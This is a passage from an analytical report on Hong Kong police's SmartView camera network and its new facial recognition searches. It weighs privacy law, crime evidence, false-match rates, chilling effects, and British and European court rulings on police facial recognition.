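| Weighing the severity of the problem against the intrusion | Officers must consider whether they need SmartView and whether the cameras and period fit the case |
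| Consulting the people affected, where practicable | They have held talks with mall owners; no consultation of shoppers reported |
| Notices naming the operator and the specific purpose | Required near the government's own cameras, optional near third-party cameras |
| A log of access to the system | They log every face search |
| Regular reviews of whether the cameras are still needed | Officials will consider expanding beyond 60,000 cameras |

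The police could meet the standard of strong justification in many cases. Searching for a murderer or for a person with dementia who has been missing since the morning would easily meet it. Searching for someone who stole a bottle of shampoo probably would not, though the police's two internal tests, as reported, would not rule it out.

### Why Laguna City got a compliance check

On 13 November 2026, three days before facial recognition went live in SmartView, the Commissioner's office opened a compliance check on the management company of Laguna City, a private housing estate in Lam Tin. The company was installing gates that recognise residents' faces, a much smaller system than SmartView. In a compliance check, the office asks an organisation for information to see whether it is following the ordinance. Opening one does not mean the office has found a breach.

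The office acted on its own initiative and said more than 8,000 households might be involved, according to *Facial recognition gates at Hong Kong's Laguna City* (2026). It described facial images as "sensitive personal data" and asked the company for further information to make sure it would follow the ordinance when collecting, holding, processing and using biometric data, with particular emphasis on security. The reports do not list the office's questions.

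The company said the gates would make it easier for residents to come and go. It promised notices and meetings before the launch, which a district councillor expected in January, and said it would cooperate with the check. In its public replies, it did not say whether residents could keep using door cards or how long it would keep their facial data.

There are good reasons to treat an estate's gates differently from a police search:

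- **Registration.** The company will collect the faces of people it can identify and connect with a home. The police film mostly strangers, and it is legally uncertain whether they collect personal data about all of them.
- **Need.** A door card already opens a gate. Officers looking for a robber in a crowd may have no substitute that works nearly as well.
- **Legal powers.** The police have a duty to detect crime and will be able to use the crime exemption much more often than a property manager.
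- **Earlier contact.** The police say they consulted the Commissioner before activation, so the office may already have asked them similar questions. No report mentions that the Laguna City company did the same.

The last reason is probably the best explanation for the different treatment. The office could also be checking SmartView without having announced it.

Some of the differences weaken the police's case. Residents can ask the company questions before they register, and they may be able to refuse. Someone walking through a connected mall might not know about the police link and could avoid a face search only by staying away. The number of people affected is also far larger than one estate's population. The police have no crime exemption from the security principle, which the office emphasised at Laguna City.

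The office's older guidance on biometric data recommends turning images into templates as soon as possible, safely discarding the originals, and storing the templates so that nobody can easily convert them back into pictures. That makes sense for a gate, which only has to recognise residents, but it is harder for the police to follow because an officer needs some of the pictures to check a match. The police could compromise by keeping only images of likely matches, but they have not said whether they do.

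The Commissioner is willing to act firmly on biometric data. In 2024 the office ordered Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that had scanned the faces and irises of 8,302 people in Hong Kong, to stop all operations there. The office had found breaches in six respects, according to The Standard's *Iris scanning Worldcoin crypto project contravenes Hong Kong's privacy ordinance*.

Digital Watch's *Hong Kong checks AI privacy compliance across sectors* reported that between January and May 2026 the office also examined how 60 organisations, including some government departments, used AI, and found no breach. Those checks ended months before the October trial of facial recognition, so even if they included the police, they could not have tested how officers use it.

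### The unpublished privacy impact assessment

The PCPD recommends completing a privacy impact assessment before installing or using cameras. The assessor should consider the nature of the data, the number of people affected and the harm that mishandling could cause.

The Hong Kong Police Force said on its SmartView page that it had commissioned an independent consultancy to assess "installing CCTVs in public places". In June 2026 the page did not name the consultancy, link to a report or mention facial recognition. No published copy of the assessment has been found.

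It is also unclear whether the consultant assessed facial recognition. The wording on the SmartView page suggests a study of the cameras themselves, perhaps done before the police chose the face recognition software. However, the expansion budget put to lawmakers in February 2026 included money for a privacy impact assessment, so the police may have commissioned a new or updated one. According to am730, a third party also reviewed the mall link, and this may have been the same consultant.

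An assessment that covers only the installation of cameras would not be enough for the current SmartView system. Facial recognition adds face templates and possible false matches, and the mall link adds people filmed by another organisation for its own purposes. Both change the risks that the Commissioner's office recommends assessing.

The police could have good reasons to withhold parts of the report, such as details of the network that would help a hacker. They could still publish its date, scope and main recommendations. Even a short summary could show whether the consultant had considered facial recognition and malls, and whose data the police keep for 180 days.

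## The claim that the system protects law-abiding citizens

When Joe Chow announced the start date on 14 November 2026, he said that facial recognition was "a protection" for good citizens and "a form of surveillance" for people trying to commit crimes. 香港文匯報 reported that he hoped would-be offenders would think harder about the consequences. The Chinese word he used for protection, 保障, can also mean a guarantee. AFP's French report, which Noovo Info carried, translated it as a "garantie" for law-abiding citizens, which is a stronger word because something can protect people without guaranteeing their safety.

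The remark combines the claim that facial recognition makes people safer with the claim that it has no downside for innocent people. Chow implied the second claim by describing the technology as surveillance only for offenders. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

### The cases that SmartView helped solve

The police keep a running total of the criminal cases that SmartView has helped them "detect", a term police generally use to mean identifying the offender.

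| Up to | Cases | Arrests |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 97 | – |
| July 2025 | 351 | – |
| End of 2025 | about 750 | about 1,300 |
| 30 June 2026 | 1,659 | – |
| 31 October 2026 | 2,192 | 2,831 |

Chow called the July 2025 figure inspiring, according to RTHK's *CCTV cameras effective in stopping crime* (2025). The Standard reported the totals for the end of 2025, 星島日報 reported the figure for June 2026, and 香港文匯報 reported the figures for October.

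The number of cases rose from about 54 a month in 2025 to about 144 a month in the first ten months of 2026. But during 2025 the network grew from just over 600 cameras to about 11,000, including those of third parties. In 2026 the published camera count barely changed, and the monthly number of cases stayed roughly level. The number of cases therefore seems to depend mainly on how many cameras officers can search.

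SmartView helps with a small share of Hong Kong's crime. The police recorded 94,747 crimes in 2024, and 44,480 of them were frauds, which street cameras can seldom help solve. If the number of other crimes has stayed about the same, SmartView now helps with three or four in every hundred of them. That is a respectable contribution from a network that covers only part of the city, especially as the cases include murders, robberies and woundings.

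Almost none of this is evidence about facial recognition. The police first tried it in October 2026, after all 1,659 cases up to June and most of the 533 that followed. If those 533 were spread evenly over four months, about 94% of all the cases came before the trial. Officers solved those earlier cases by watching footage, reading number plates and following people from camera to camera by eye.

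### What would have happened without the cameras

A case that SmartView "helped detect" could be one that the police would never have solved otherwise, or one in which a detective already had a witness, a fingerprint and a clip from a shop's own camera, and added a SmartView clip to the file. The police have not published a breakdown, so the total can't show how many offenders would have escaped without the network.

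Two recent cases from 星島日報's headlines illustrate the difference. In October a man with a knife fled from a market in Kai Yip Estate on a bus, and the police used SmartView to find and stop the bus. Visiting camera owners one by one would probably have taken too long. In November the police solved two burglaries in Pat Heung after SmartView led them to a suspicious vehicle. They might eventually have traced the vehicle from private cameras. Neither headline mentions a face search.

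In July 2025 Chow said that the cameras had effectively prevented street crime, and in February 2026 he said that expanding the network would help keep crime rates under control, according to RTHK's *More CCTV 'puts police streets ahead in crime fight'* (2026). More solved cases could support these claims indirectly, because people who expect to be caught may decide not to commit a crime. They are not direct evidence of prevention, though, since the cameras did not prevent the crimes that were solved.

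Chow's best evidence that the system prevents crime is that Hong Kong had no robberies in September. He also told reporters that the system had greatly improved the detection rate, according to 星島日報.

A month without robberies is more impressive the more robberies the city normally has. If robberies happen independently at an average of *m* a month, the chance of a month with none is *e*⁻ᵐ. With an average of three, that is about 5%, so luck alone would produce such a month every year or two. With an average of eight, it is about one in 3,000, so a month with none would probably mean that something had changed. That change could be more patrols, the arrest of one busy gang or a general fall in street crime. Facial recognition cannot explain the month without robberies, because the trial began in October.

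Comparing crime before and after the cameras arrived could also overstate their effect. Senior Superintendent Leung Ming-leung told the November briefing that the first phase had concentrated on crime black spots, according to The Standard. A street often becomes a black spot after an unusually bad year, and the next year is likely to be better even without cameras, an effect called regression to the mean. A fair test would compare streets that received cameras with similar streets that did not.

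### What controlled studies have found

Piza, Welsh, Farrington and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention*, combined 76 evaluations, most of them British or American, that compared areas with and without cameras. Crime fell by about 13% in the camera areas relative to the others, with the largest and most consistent reductions in car parks. Cameras reduced vehicle and property crime, but the researchers found no significant effect on violent crime. Systems that staff actively watched reduced crime more than those that only recorded.

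These results moderately support Chow's first claim. They suggest that SmartView prevents some thefts, and its live monitoring should help. They give less reason to think it prevents murders or woundings, perhaps because people who attack someone in anger rarely look for cameras first.

The evidence on solving crimes is more favourable. Ashby (2017), in *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool*, examined about 250,000 crimes on British railways. Investigators had footage in 45% of cases and found it useful in 29%. Most types of crime were more likely to be solved when there was useful footage. The study was observational, so cases with useful footage may have been easier to solve for other reasons, but the pattern fits what the Hong Kong police report.

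There is much less research on facial recognition itself. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Johnson, Johnson, Topalli and colleagues, 2024) compared 268 cities over more than two decades and found that police use of the technology was associated with lower rates of serious violence and murder. This gives Chow some support, but cities chose whether and when to adopt the technology, and those that did may also have improved their policing in other ways. American police have mostly used the software to identify suspects from pictures, so the study has little bearing on live searches of a street.

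Hong Kong could produce better evidence cheaply. The police plan to add more than 20,000 cameras a year and can't install them all at once. If they published monthly crime figures for streets that already have cameras and for similar streets still waiting, researchers could estimate the effect. Public money is also at stake. RTHK reported in February that the yearly cost of monitoring and maintaining the network will rise from HK$73 million to more than HK$240 million within a decade.

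### Finding missing people

Chow's claim is plausible for missing people. Someone with dementia may be unable to ask for help or give an address, and a few hours outdoors in summer heat can be fatal. Software that checks many cameras at once could find such a person sooner than officers watching the same footage.

The main example is still the care home resident whom the police found within 90 minutes in the October trial. METROHK's *天眼系統助警破案逾二千宗* (2026) adds that the resident had dementia. It doesn't report how long officers took to get a useful sighting after entering the photograph, which is the time that matters most for judging the software.

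A much longer search that summer began after a woman with a mental illness left her home in Tseung Kwan O on 24 July and her family reported her missing the next day. Officers went through a large amount of footage, including SmartView's, and narrowed the search to hillsides near a cemetery. Rescuers found her on a slope at Lei Yue Mun on 3 August, scratched but conscious, according to 香港文匯報's *警方跨部門海陸空聯合搜救 鯉魚門尋回離家失蹤10日女子* (2026).

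It would be unfair to credit the whole difference between ten days and 90 minutes to facial recognition, because the woman was on a hillside, where street cameras could not see her. A face search might have found her last appearance on camera sooner, and perhaps saved days, but people would still have had to search the slopes. The two cases suggest that the software will help most when the missing person stays in busy streets.

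### How many innocent people the software would flag

The cost to innocent people starts with false matches. The following illustration uses invented error rates.

If the police ran a live search for one wanted person on 100 cameras, each capturing 20,000 faces a day, the software would make 2 million comparisons a day. It would produce about 20 false alerts a day if it wrongly matched one face in 100,000, or about two if it wrongly matched one in a million.

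| Search on 100 cameras | Error rate of 1 in 100,000 | Error rate of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| One wanted face, one day | 20 false alerts | 2 false alerts |
| One wanted face, 30 days | 600 | 60 |
| 50 wanted faces, one day | 1,000 | 100 |

An officer would probably dismiss most of these alerts after comparing the two pictures and seeing two different people, and the passer-by would never know. The harm comes from the alerts that an officer wrongly accepts as matches. If officers accepted one in ten, the search in the first row would lead them to two innocent people a day at the higher error rate and one every five days at the lower rate.

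False alerts also affect some people more than others. The 2 million faces include many people counted more than once because they pass several cameras, and the software sometimes mistakes people who resemble the suspect for the suspect. Someone with such a resemblance who commutes past ten of the cameras could set off repeated alerts, while most residents would never set off one.

The figures from London's Metropolitan Police are much better than these. In the year to September 2025, its live facial recognition cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and produced ten false alerts, by the force's own count, and officers made 962 arrests using the system. That is about one false alert for every 315,000 faces. The cameras were searching for thousands of wanted people at once, so the error rate for any single wanted face must be far lower.

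Mansfield's independent test of the software that the London force used, reported in the *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023), helps to separate the two rates. At the recommended setting, the software wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 when the list held 10,000 wanted people, and about one in 60,000 when it held 1,000. Both results equal one error in 60 million comparisons. Software with that error rate, running on the 100 imaginary cameras, would produce one false alert a month when searching for one person, but about 33 a day when searching for 1,000.

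The number of faces the police search for at once therefore matters as much as the quality of the software. If they search for one murderer or one missing grandparent at a time, Chow's claim that good citizens need not worry about mistakes could be nearly true. The claim is much weaker if they search for everyone with an outstanding warrant. The police have not published how many faces a live search may include.

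London's results may also not apply to Hong Kong. The Metropolitan Police mostly used cameras on vans, which officers placed where people walked towards them in good light. Many SmartView cameras point down from lampposts. Eight of London's ten false alerts involved black people, although with so few errors, chance may explain part of the imbalance. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, found that many programs made more false matches among East Asian faces than among white ones, but several developed in China did not. The system might therefore work well in Hong Kong if the program is well chosen, but it might perform worse than London's if not.

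Hong Kong does not publish SmartView's error rate, or the number of alerts and false alerts. The London force publishes such counts after its deployments and still made those 962 arrests, which is fairly good evidence that a police force can reveal how often its software is wrong without helping offenders escape.

### The argument that the innocent have nothing to fear

Chow's remark is a short version of an old argument, which is stronger than critics sometimes allow. If a computer compares a nurse's face with a robber's, finds no match and deletes the nurse's image, the nurse has lost nothing that most people would notice. A police officer could have stood on the same corner and looked at every passing face. The nurse also benefits if the robber goes to prison.

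Facial recognition can spare innocent people trouble. Officers who have only a description, such as a man of medium height in a black T-shirt, may stop several men who fit it, while a clear match could lead them to just one. Footage can also support the alibi of someone falsely accused.

One reply is that mistakes happen even when officers are supposed to check. In 2024, London police detained Shaun Thompson, a black community worker who campaigns against knife crime, after a false match, Biometric Update reported. By Thompson's own account, officers asked for fingerprints even after seeing identity documents. Thompson's experience suggests that officers may trust the computer and expect the person they stop to prove it wrong, which could make a false match harder to clear up than people usually assume.

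A single case doesn't show how common this is, and London's figures suggest it is rare. But Thompson was the kind of good citizen Chow had in mind, and the system burdened him rather than protecting him.

### Staying away from a lawful gathering

People may also give up a lawful activity because a camera might identify them, which is a loss even if the police never stop them. Researchers call this a chilling effect.

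There is some evidence that police use of facial recognition discourages people from attending events. The London Policing Ethics Panel (2019), an independent body that advised the city's mayor, surveyed more than 1,000 Londoners for its *Final Report on Live Facial Recognition*. Among those aged 16 to 24, 38% said they would stay away from an event where the police were using it. The real effect is probably smaller, because saying this in a survey is easier than missing an event, but even a quarter of that figure would be a lot of people at a large march.

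In Hong Kong, a person at a lawful march has few ways to avoid the cameras. A 2019 regulation bans face coverings at authorised as well as unlawful marches and meetings, with exceptions for reasons such as health. The Court of Final Appeal upheld it in December 2020. In March 2023, the police limited a march in Tseung Kwan O, one of the first they authorised after the pandemic, to 100 participants and required each to wear a numbered tag.

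That history makes the effect of SmartView hard to measure. Large protests had stopped years before facial recognition arrived, and people had many other reasons to stay at home. Facial recognition may deter few people now because there are few marches to join. It would matter more if lawful protest revived, because anyone deciding whether to join would have to assume that the police could identify everyone in the crowd.

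The police could reduce this fear without giving up much by publicly promising not to run face searches at authorised gatherings, except to find a named suspect in a serious crime. This promise would be easier to understand than the superintendent's general limit, and it would be easier to hold the police to it.

### When a good citizen becomes a suspect

Chow's remark relies on people knowing whether they are breaking the law. They know this when they commit robbery, but sedition is harder to recognise, because the police may regard what someone considers criticism of the government as inciting hatred of it.

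In November 2025 a fire at Wang Fuk Court, a housing complex in Tai Po, killed 168 people. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Hong Kong (China) 2025* says the authorities quickly suppressed calls for accountability and arrested at least four people. Press reports at the time said one of them was a student who had called for an independent inquiry by handing out leaflets near a railway station. The government said it was acting against people who were exploiting the disaster to endanger national security.

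An arrest is not a conviction, and the police may have had unpublished evidence. But many people would regard asking for an inquiry into 168 deaths as good citizenship. If the police treat such a request as a possible crime, people can go from being protected by facial recognition to being watched with it without knowingly doing anything wrong.

This objection is more to the offences than to the software, since the police arrested people for leaflets before they had facial recognition. But the software reduces the effort of finding them. Identifying an unknown person who left a leaflet on a wall once took days of watching footage, and officers might not have bothered. If it takes ten minutes, they can enforce a broad offence far more thoroughly, and people lose some of the freedom they had in practice without any change in the law.

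### Chow's answer on abuse

Chow said he understood the public's concern about privacy. According to 星島日報, he told reporters that the system definitely must not be abused and that officers could not use it whenever they liked, because it follows a principle of checks and balances. His Cantonese phrase, 唔可以, can mean either "cannot" or "must not". The second reading is more plausible, since any camera system can be abused. Read that way, the remark is a fairly reasonable rule for officers, though the checks he referred to are the internal ones the police described at the briefing.

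His predecessor, Raymond Siu, offered reassurance in 2024 by promising that the police would use such technology lawfully, the South China Morning Post reported. That promise should reassure people who fear a rogue officer looking up a former partner, but it does less for people who fear the law itself, since a face search for somebody who handed out leaflets could be lawful.

Eric Lai, the Georgetown scholar who criticised the lack of independent oversight in 2025, also questioned whether officials properly considered human rights when they bought the technology, according to the AFP report carried by Space War. Chow's answer a year later did not cover the purchase. Lai's question is sensible because the choice of software largely determines how many innocent people the system flags.

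### What Hong Kong people think

Chow said in February that "times have changed" since society opposed street cameras. In press reports of the interview, he did not cite a survey to support this, and the police have not cited one in their reported statements since. He may still be right, because many residents have got used to cameras in lifts, shops and buses, and almost everyone would want to find a missing parent quickly.

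The clearest sign of opposition is from August 2019, when protesters in Kwun Tong cut down a "smart" lamppost because they feared it could recognise faces. The government said it could not. The protesters were not a representative sample of the city's residents, and public opinion may have changed in the seven years since.

A good poll would have to ask about particular uses, because a single question about whether people support SmartView would hide how support varies between them. In the London survey, 57% of people accepted police use of live facial recognition in general. More than four in five accepted it for serious crime, but only about half for minor offences. A Hong Kong survey might well find a similar pattern, with large majorities in favour of searching for murderers and missing people with dementia, and much less support for searching for shoplifters or people handing out leaflets.

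Such a poll is also harder to run now. The Hong Kong Public Opinion Research Institute, the city's best-known independent pollster, suspended its self-funded surveys in February 2025, a month after national security police searched its office. Another organisation could run one, but people may hesitate to criticise the police to a stranger on the telephone, so a large majority in favour would be weaker evidence in Hong Kong than in London.

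## The constitutional right to privacy and two foreign court cases

Even if most Hong Kong residents support SmartView, a court could hold that its face searches breach their constitutional right to privacy. That right ranks above the privacy ordinance and covers more than personal data, so the police could follow all six of the ordinance's data protection principles and still violate it.

### Article 14 and Article 30

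Article 14 of the Hong Kong Bill of Rights protects people against "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy, family, home or correspondence. The Bill of Rights took effect in June 1991 and copies the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 39 of the Basic Law entrenches it and allows restrictions on rights only as "prescribed by law".

Article 30 of the Basic Law protects the freedom and privacy of communication. The authorities may inspect communications for public security or criminal investigations, but only "in accordance with legal procedures". A person's face in the street is not a communication, so anyone who objects to a facial recognition search would have to rely mainly on Article 14 of the Hong Kong Bill of Rights.

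In 2005 the Court of Final Appeal, Hong Kong's top court, held that to meet the "prescribed by law" requirement, a law giving officials discretion must indicate the scope of that discretion clearly enough. It struck out part of a police power to restrict demonstrations because the wording was too vague. A challenger could therefore argue that SmartView's rules are too vague or too hard to find. Even if the rules are clear, the challenger could argue that the searches go too far.

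### The four steps of Hysan

Courts test whether a restriction goes too far by asking whether it is proportionate. Hong Kong's current test comes from a 2016 dispute over planning limits on a property company's buildings. Webb-site's *Hysan Development v Town Planning Board* (2016) summarises its four steps:

1. Does the restriction pursue a legitimate aim?
2. Is it rationally connected to that aim?
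3. Is it no more than necessary to achieve the aim?
4. Does it strike a reasonable balance between the benefit to society and the harm to the right, or does it put an unacceptably harsh burden on the individual?

The Court of Final Appeal added the fourth step in that case. According to Conventus Law (2016), the test applies whenever someone challenges a government decision on the basis of rights. It would therefore cover a police decision to search for a face. At the third step, judges can choose a more lenient version that asks only whether the restriction is manifestly without reasonable foundation, which would make the search much easier for the police to justify.

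A search for a murderer on cameras near the scene should pass all four steps. A live search of 100 cameras for someone who stole a bottle of shampoo would also have a legitimate aim and might well find the thief. It might be necessary if the police had no other lead. The objection is about balance, because the software would process the faces of a huge number of people to solve a trivial crime.

However, the court in *Hysan* suggested that the fourth step would rarely change the result once a restriction had passed the first three. The legal scholar Johannes Chan criticised this in an article summarised in HKU Law's *Johannes Chan on Proportionality after Hysan (HKLJ)* (2019), arguing that the third and fourth steps serve different purposes and that judges may not apply the fourth rigorously if they regard it as secondary. The shampoo case suggests that Chan is right, since a search can be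 the least intrusive method that works and still do more harm than its benefits justify.

### The surveillance order that failed in 2006

Hong Kong's courts have already found a surveillance system unconstitutional. In August 2005, Chief Executive Donald Tsang published an executive order on covert surveillance, after remarks by judges in two criminal cases had cast doubt on the legality of such surveillance. The order required a fairly senior officer to authorise each operation and a more senior one to review it regularly. Two activists, Koo Sze-yiu and Leung Kwok-hung, soon challenged the order.

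Justice Hartmann ruled in their favour in February 2006, in the Hong Kong Judiciary's *Leung Kwok Hung and Another v. HKSAR* (2006). He accepted that covert surveillance was an essential tool against crime, but held that the order was only a set of administrative directions, not the "legal procedures" that Article 30 requires. It directed government employees and did "not bind Hong Kong residents generally", according to the South China Morning Post's *Judge rules snooping operations unlawful*. He also struck down part of an old statute that let the authorities intercept messages whenever they thought the public interest required it.

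Hong Kong's Court of Appeal upheld the ruling on the order, and the government did not appeal that point further. The Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal's *Koo Sze Yiu v Chief Executive of the HKSAR* (2006) therefore dealt only with the remedy. The lower courts had declared the system valid for six months. The top court instead suspended the finding of unconstitutionality for the same period, so officers could keep using the system but people could still sue over what they did. The Hong Kong government's *Interception of Communications and Covert Surveillance* (2006), a paper for lawmakers, set out the preparations for a replacement law, and the legislature passed the covert surveillance statute, Cap. 589, that August.

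The 2005 order closely resembles SmartView's internal rules, which also rely on approval and later review within the force. If anything, the order was more open, because the government published it. However, secretly listening to private conversations is more intrusive than checking faces in a street, and "legal procedures" is probably a stricter requirement than "prescribed by law". The case therefore supports a challenge to SmartView by analogy but does not decide it.

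### What the National Security Law changes

In 2021 the Court of Final Appeal considered how the National Security Law fits with these rights, in a case about bail for the publisher Jimmy Lai. The court held that it could not review the law for consistency with the Basic Law or the International Covenant, according to the Hong Kong Department of Justice's official summary, *HKSAR v Lai Chee Ying*.

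But the court also held that judges must, as far as possible, read the bail provision compatibly with the rights affirmed in Articles 4 and 5. It therefore interpreted "acts endangering national security" to mean acts that could amount to an offence, which is much narrower than anything officials might consider a threat. The court still set aside Lai's bail.

Someone could challenge SmartView without challenging the National Security Law. Even in a security case, officers search the cameras under ordinary police powers, and a challenger could argue that the usual constitutional limits on those powers still apply. Article 62 gives the National Security Law priority over inconsistent local laws, so it would help the police only if they could identify a conflict, and it is hard to see why a duty to publish clear rules on face searches would create one. The 2021 ruling also depended on Beijing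 having made the law, so it does not give the same protection to the 2024 security ordinance, which Hong Kong's own legislature passed.

The police would still have two advantages in a security case. A court might give national security great weight when balancing the benefits of a search against its harm. If the Committee for Safeguarding National Security had made the decision, a court would probably not hear a challenge on its merits. In 2024 Hong Kong's Court of Appeal refused Lai permission to appeal over the committee's immunity from review and found none of his arguments reasonably arguable, according to JURIST's *Hong Kong court affirms national security committee decisions not amenable to judicial* (2024).

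### Bridges and the vans in Cardiff

Hong Kong has no judgment on police facial recognition, so a court there would probably consider foreign cases. The best-known British case concerns the use of the technology on a man who was doing nothing unusual in a shopping street.

On 21 December 2017, South Wales Police parked a van with facial recognition cameras in Queen Street, Cardiff, and ran the system from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. The software compared passers-by with a watchlist of one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 other suspects. The system produced ten possible matches, of which two were wrong, and officers made two arrests.

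Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said he passed within about ten feet of the van and saw no warning until he was close to it. He also complained about a second deployment, outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on either watchlist. The force had used the system about 50 times by April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018.

Bridges lost at first, but won on three of five grounds in the English Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020):

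| Bridges's argument | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The interference with his privacy was not "in accordance with the law" | Won | Officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where |
| It was disproportionate | Lost | The effect on him was negligible |
| The force's data protection impact assessment was flawed | Won | It wrongly assumed that the system respected the right to privacy |
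| The force's policy document did not meet a new statute | Lost | Both deployments came before the statute, and the force was still revising the document |
| The force had not properly considered discrimination | Won | It had never checked the software for bias by race or sex |

The judges called the main defects the "who question" and the "where question". One force document allowed the watchlist to include "other persons where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone who interested the police. For locations, the force had only described the kinds of event where it had tried the system. Leaving the choice to a commander of a certain rank did not solve the problem, because the commander had no criteria to follow.

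The judges accepted that a police force's own policy can count as "law", provided the force publishes it. They also considered it "crucial" that the system almost instantly deleted the data of people who did not match, without anyone seeing it. The force kept the ordinary video for 31 days, the same limit as SmartView's.

On proportionality, Bridges argued that the court should count the effect on everyone who had walked past the cameras. The judges replied that many negligible effects do not add up to a serious one, since balancing is "not a question of simple multiplication". This reasoning is convincing for a scan that keeps no data, but less so for a system that keeps a record of each person, because the records become more useful for tracking people as they accumulate.

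The police had also relied on the officers who checked each match. The judges held that this "human failsafe" did not satisfy the duty to consider discrimination, partly because people misidentify faces too. They found that the force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased, but they did not find that it was.

### What happened in Britain after Bridges

British police forces kept using facial recognition after the judgment but wrote more detailed policies for it. In April 2026, two High Court judges upheld the policy that London's Metropolitan Police had adopted in September 2024. The claimants were Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, the community worker whom police had stopped after the software wrongly matched him to a picture of his brother.

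According to the High Court of Justice's official summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the policy allows live facial recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and important sites, or where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person is likely to be present. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior authorisation. Before every deployment, the decision-maker must assess whether it is proportionate, including whether it might deter lawful protest. The judges found that these rules corrected the faults identified in *Bridges*.

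The ruling is narrow. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. They challenged only the 2024 version, so the court did not decide whether the police had treated Thompson lawfully that February. Page (2026) also concluded in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* on the day of the ruling that the case was "set to be appealed".

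When the court ruled, Parliament had not passed a statute specifically on police facial recognition, so British forces were still relying on general police powers, data protection law and their own policies. The Home Office had opened a consultation on a new legal framework in December 2025.

### Glukhin and the cardboard protester

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Glukhin did not block anyone or damage anything. The next day the police found pictures of the journey on the messaging service Telegram. They identified Glukhin within two days, collected station footage and arrested him on the underground a week after the protest.

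Glukhin said officers told him that facial recognition cameras had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to notify the authorities before demonstrating with the cardboard figure, which counted as a "quickly (de)assembled object".

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used facial recognition to identify Glukhin. He could not prove this himself because Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology. The judges pointed to the speed of the identification, the lack of any other explanation and the Russian government's failure to deny it.

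The court found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to freedom of expression and private life. It had "strong doubts" that Russian law was clear enough, since the law allowed the police to process biometric data for any judicial proceedings and did not limit whom they could target. The court also considered live facial recognition so intrusive that it needs the highest level of justification, and found that a peaceful protester's minor offence fell far short of that. It added that using the technology against such people could discourage others from protesting.

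The court expressly declined to decide whether police facial recognition is justified in general. Cocito (2024) likewise interpreted the judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* to mean that the technology is highly intrusive but not inherently contrary to human rights.

### How SmartView compares

Neither judgment binds Hong Kong's courts. Article 84 of the Basic Law allows them to refer to precedents from other common law jurisdictions, such as *Bridges*, and they have often cited the European court because the rights it applies are similar to Hong Kong's. A Hong Kong judge could find both cases useful or decide that their facts are too different.

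| | South Wales trial (unlawful) | London's 2024 policy (lawful) | SmartView, from public statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom police may look for | Open-ended, including people wanted for "intelligence" | Detailed criteria | Crime investigations and high-risk missing people; no minimum seriousness reported |
| Where | No criteria | Three defined situations | Cameras that fit the investigation |
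| Who approves | A commander where possible | Senior officers, after a proportionality assessment | An inspector or above |
| Faces that do not match | Deleted almost instantly | Deleted immediately | Unclear; police keep some facial recognition data for up to 180 days |
| Are the rules public? | Partly | Yes | Described to the press; full text not published |

Other differences favour the police. Their system also searches recorded footage, which is more focused than scanning everyone in a shopping street. They log each use, whereas Russian police did not have to record theirs. Two of the grounds on which Bridges won would be hard to repeat, because Hong Kong does not impose a general duty on public bodies to consider equality, and its privacy ordinance does not require an impact assessment.

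But South Wales Police used a few cameras for eight hours at a time, put up large signs and handed out cards explaining the system. The judges who rejected Bridges's proportionality argument relied on the operation's limited time and area and its openness. SmartView is a permanent, citywide network. The English judges also noted that Bridges had challenged two particular deployments, and that if somebody challenged a general policy, a court might have to weigh its effect on everyone.

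*Glukhin* is harder to apply. Glukhin's exact offence could not arise in Hong Kong, because only larger meetings and processions require notice to the police, not a lone protest. Chu Kai-pong, who was jailed for sedition over a T-shirt, is a closer comparison. He was also peaceful, but a Hong Kong court would be unlikely to call sedition a minor offence. Because sedition is a crime, the police could use face searches against a peaceful protester and still keep their promise to use them only for crime and missing people.

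### Whether SmartView would survive a challenge

The police's best argument is that the purpose of each search limits its scope. They may look only for someone connected with a crime or for a missing person at high risk, which excludes the vague "intelligence" category that led the court to rule against the South Wales system. Two internal tests then tie the cameras and hours to the case, which addresses the "where question". The judges in *Bridges* suggested that clear rules on whom to look for might largely settle where to look. The privacy ordinance, the logs and the review of results add protection, and neither British court demanded a special statute.

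A challenger's best argument is that the public cannot read these rules, which an officer has only summarised at a press briefing. That summary, as reported, sets no minimum seriousness for the crime and no limit on the length or size of a live search. The 180-day limit makes this worse, because the police might be keeping the kind of data that the English judges considered it crucial to delete immediately.

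The challenger seems to have the better case on whether the rules are "prescribed by law", at least for live searches. The police have the better case on proportionality when they search for murderers, robbers or missing people with dementia. A court could well uphold such a search in principle and still object to the lack of detailed rules. The police could fix much of this problem before anyone sued by publishing a detailed policy, as London's police did. A Hong Kong court might also be less demanding than the English one, particularly if the police argued that detailed rules would help offenders.

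### No reported challenge so far

No court challenge to SmartView's facial recognition had been reported by early December 2026, less than three weeks after activation. An applicant for judicial review in Hong Kong must normally apply promptly and within three months, so a challenge to the decision to switch the system on would be due by mid-February 2027 unless a court extended the time. Someone affected by a later search could challenge that search separately.

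A challenger might not need to prove that the police had searched for them. In *Koo Sze Yiu*, the activists relied on their belief that they were targets and on the public's interest in lawful surveillance, and the courts let them proceed. Money may be a bigger obstacle, since a court can order a losing applicant to pay the government's legal costs.

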